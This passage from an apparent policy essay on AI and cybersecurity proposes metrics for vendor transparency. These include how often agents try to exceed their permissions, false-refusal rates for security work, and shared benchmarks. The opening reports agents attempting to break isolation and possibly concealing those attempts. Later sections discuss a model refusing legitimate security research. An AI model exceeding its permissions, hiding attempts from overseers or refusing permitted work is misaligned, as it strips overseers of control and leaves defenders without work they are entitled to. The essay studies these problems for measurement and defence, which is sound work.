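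The outside investigation of the July intrusion couldn't settle the disagreement, because its terms excluded both the agents' training and OpenAI's safeguards.

AI companies could help by publishing how often their agents try to exceed their permissions and how often they succeed. Suppose agents made 50 attempts in 1,000 test runs, and 20 succeeded. If the company then improved its isolation and saw 50 attempts in another 1,000 runs but no successes, security practitioners would have been right that ordinary precautions could contain the agents. Safety researchers would still want to know why the agents kept trying. If later models tried more often or began to defeat the new isolation, that would support the researchers' forecast. The company would also have to check for hidden attempts, because a model that had learned to conceal them would otherwise appear safer.

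Breakthrough Journal describes a cycle of alarming reports followed by debunkings. The two writers, who say they have no special expertise in AI, observe that some people treat AI developers' own warnings as evidence of danger, while others treat them as an excuse to slow down expensive investment. A commercial interest can't settle who is right, because a company may profit from a true warning. The writers prefer to examine how a particular harm could come about. For a cyberattack, that would mean naming the kind of system at risk, what the attacker could do with a model that they couldn't do before, and what might stop them.

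### Threat reports that also sell

AI companies publish reports on how attackers misuse their models, such as Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* argues that these reports are both disclosure and marketing, because they show customers that the company noticed the misuse, stopped it and added protections. Forrester also thinks AI companies deserve some credit for being more open than the many security vendors that admit to breaches only when they have to, and often make customers sign a confidentiality agreement to learn any details. A security team that dismissed the AI companies' reports as advertising would lose information that only those companies have.

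A provider can describe only the misuse it knows about, and it has little commercial reason to publicise cases it handled badly. It could estimate how much misuse it misses by hiring testers to pose as attackers and counting how many its monitoring catches.

A provider could also estimate how much real misuse it misses by comparing two ways of finding it. Suppose its monitoring identifies 80 malicious accounts in a month, while tips from victims and other companies identify 50, including 40 of the same accounts. Monitoring found 80% of the accounts in the tips, which suggests that its 80 accounts were about 80% of all malicious accounts, or about 100 in total. The two methods together found 90, so they missed about ten. The real number would be higher if both methods tended to find the same careless attackers, but publishing the estimate would at least show that threat reports don't include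 every case.

### Numbers that defenders need

No public record shows how often the AI tools that defenders use miss attacks, mislead analysts or refuse legitimate work. The experiments described earlier provide some figures, but mostly for models and prototypes rather than finished products in daily use. Cloudflare says Mythos sometimes refused legitimate security research, even though the version Cloudflare received lacked the extra safeguards on Anthropic's public models. Buyers also need to know how often such refusals happen.

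Providers could publish false-refusal rates for each type of security task every few months. Requests from approved defenders would be a good source, since providers have already checked who those defenders are. With the defenders' permission, providers could run copies of these requests through the ordinary guardrails and have people judge the answers. If 50 of 5,000 legitimate requests were refused, the true rate would probably be between 0.7% and 1.3%.

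A provider could lower the share of legitimate requests it refuses just by blocking less, so it should also publish the share of harmful requests that get through. A guardrail that refuses 1% of legitimate requests and misses 20% of harmful ones isn't necessarily better than one that refuses 5% and misses 5%. The better choice depends on how much damage the missed requests could do.

Incident reports would reveal mistakes that nobody had thought to test for. If a triage agent wrongly closed the alert about the accountant's login, the company could report what the agent had searched, which version was running and how long the attacker went unnoticed. The confidential exchange proposed by Red Hat and others could pass the lesson on to other companies. But counting reports would be a poor way to compare products. A vendor with 12 reported misses might have ten times as many customers as a vendor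 with three, or customers who check more carefully. The reports would be more useful if vendors also published how many alerts their products had handled.

Shared tests are the best of these remedies for comparing products, because every product would face the same attacks. Vendors run many of the current comparisons. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* covers one type of flaw, which lets a website's users open records that aren't theirs, and ranks Mythos 15th of 17 setups by the share of known flaws found. But Semgrep used a different scoring method for Mythos and tested it in a product designed to look for many types of flaw. Semgrep discloses both problems, but it would be better for an organiser with no product of its own to run the tests and score every product the same way.

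The organiser should include repaired code and harmless alerts, so that a tool can't do well by flagging everything. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a later experiment that tested a scanner on both flawed and repaired code. The organiser would also have to keep the test cases secret and replace them regularly, or vendors could adjust their products to pass. Hugging Face wants organisations to publish threat models, which describe the attacks a system should withstand. If vendors did this before a test, they couldn't excuse a bad result by saying their product wasn't meant to stop that kind of attack.

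### Would more openness help attackers?

A vendor that revealed that its product missed 40% of stolen logins but only 5% of phishing emails would help attackers choose a method. It could instead publish one overall rate, and show the separate rates to customers and outside examiners while it fixed the weakness. Other unpublished numbers are much less sensitive. For example, attackers would gain almost nothing from learning that a model wrongly refuses 4% of requests about log analysis.

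The curl project has had to make this kind of decision about real flaws. Since 26 October 2026, it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, and only more serious ones in private. Stenberg admits attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the lesser flaws before users get a fix. But he hopes more people will help the overloaded maintainers assess reports and check fixes. Anyone can now also challenge a severity rating. In recent years, over 90% of reports to curl fell below the severity that now requires private reporting.

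Sorting flaws by severity may become less safe as models improve. Cloudflare found that Mythos could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack. A project that handles minor flaws in public should therefore quickly repair any that an attacker might combine.

### Is there time for a debate?

R Street objects to restricted access because it keeps defenders waiting, but a long public debate before each decision could delay them too. A company can instead act first and set a date for reviewing the decision. In April, Anthropic could have restricted Mythos for four months and said which figures it would consider at the end of that period, such as the share of serious flaws that developers had repaired and how close open-weight models had come to matching Mythos.

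An early review date would have been useful, because Mythos's rivals caught up faster than some people expected. According to the penetration tester's essay, Ball predicted that other countries would have similar models "within a year or two", but a Chinese open-weight model nearly matched Mythos on one exploit test after four months.

Debate can also move quickly if people publish their evidence. Fort's tests appeared within two days of the announcement and Semgrep's within ten. Both released enough of their prompts or results for others to find weaknesses in the tests.

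Secrecy can slow the debate down. Anthropic allowed itself up to 135 days to release the documents whose hashes it had published. Attackers might have had a similar open-weight model by the time the public could check the claims used to justify the restriction. In April, an outside examiner could have checked a random sample of the withheld reports and published only the share that described real, serious flaws. A sample of 200 would have been enough to estimate that share to within about seven percentage points, and Anthropic's contractors had already reviewed almost that many reports.
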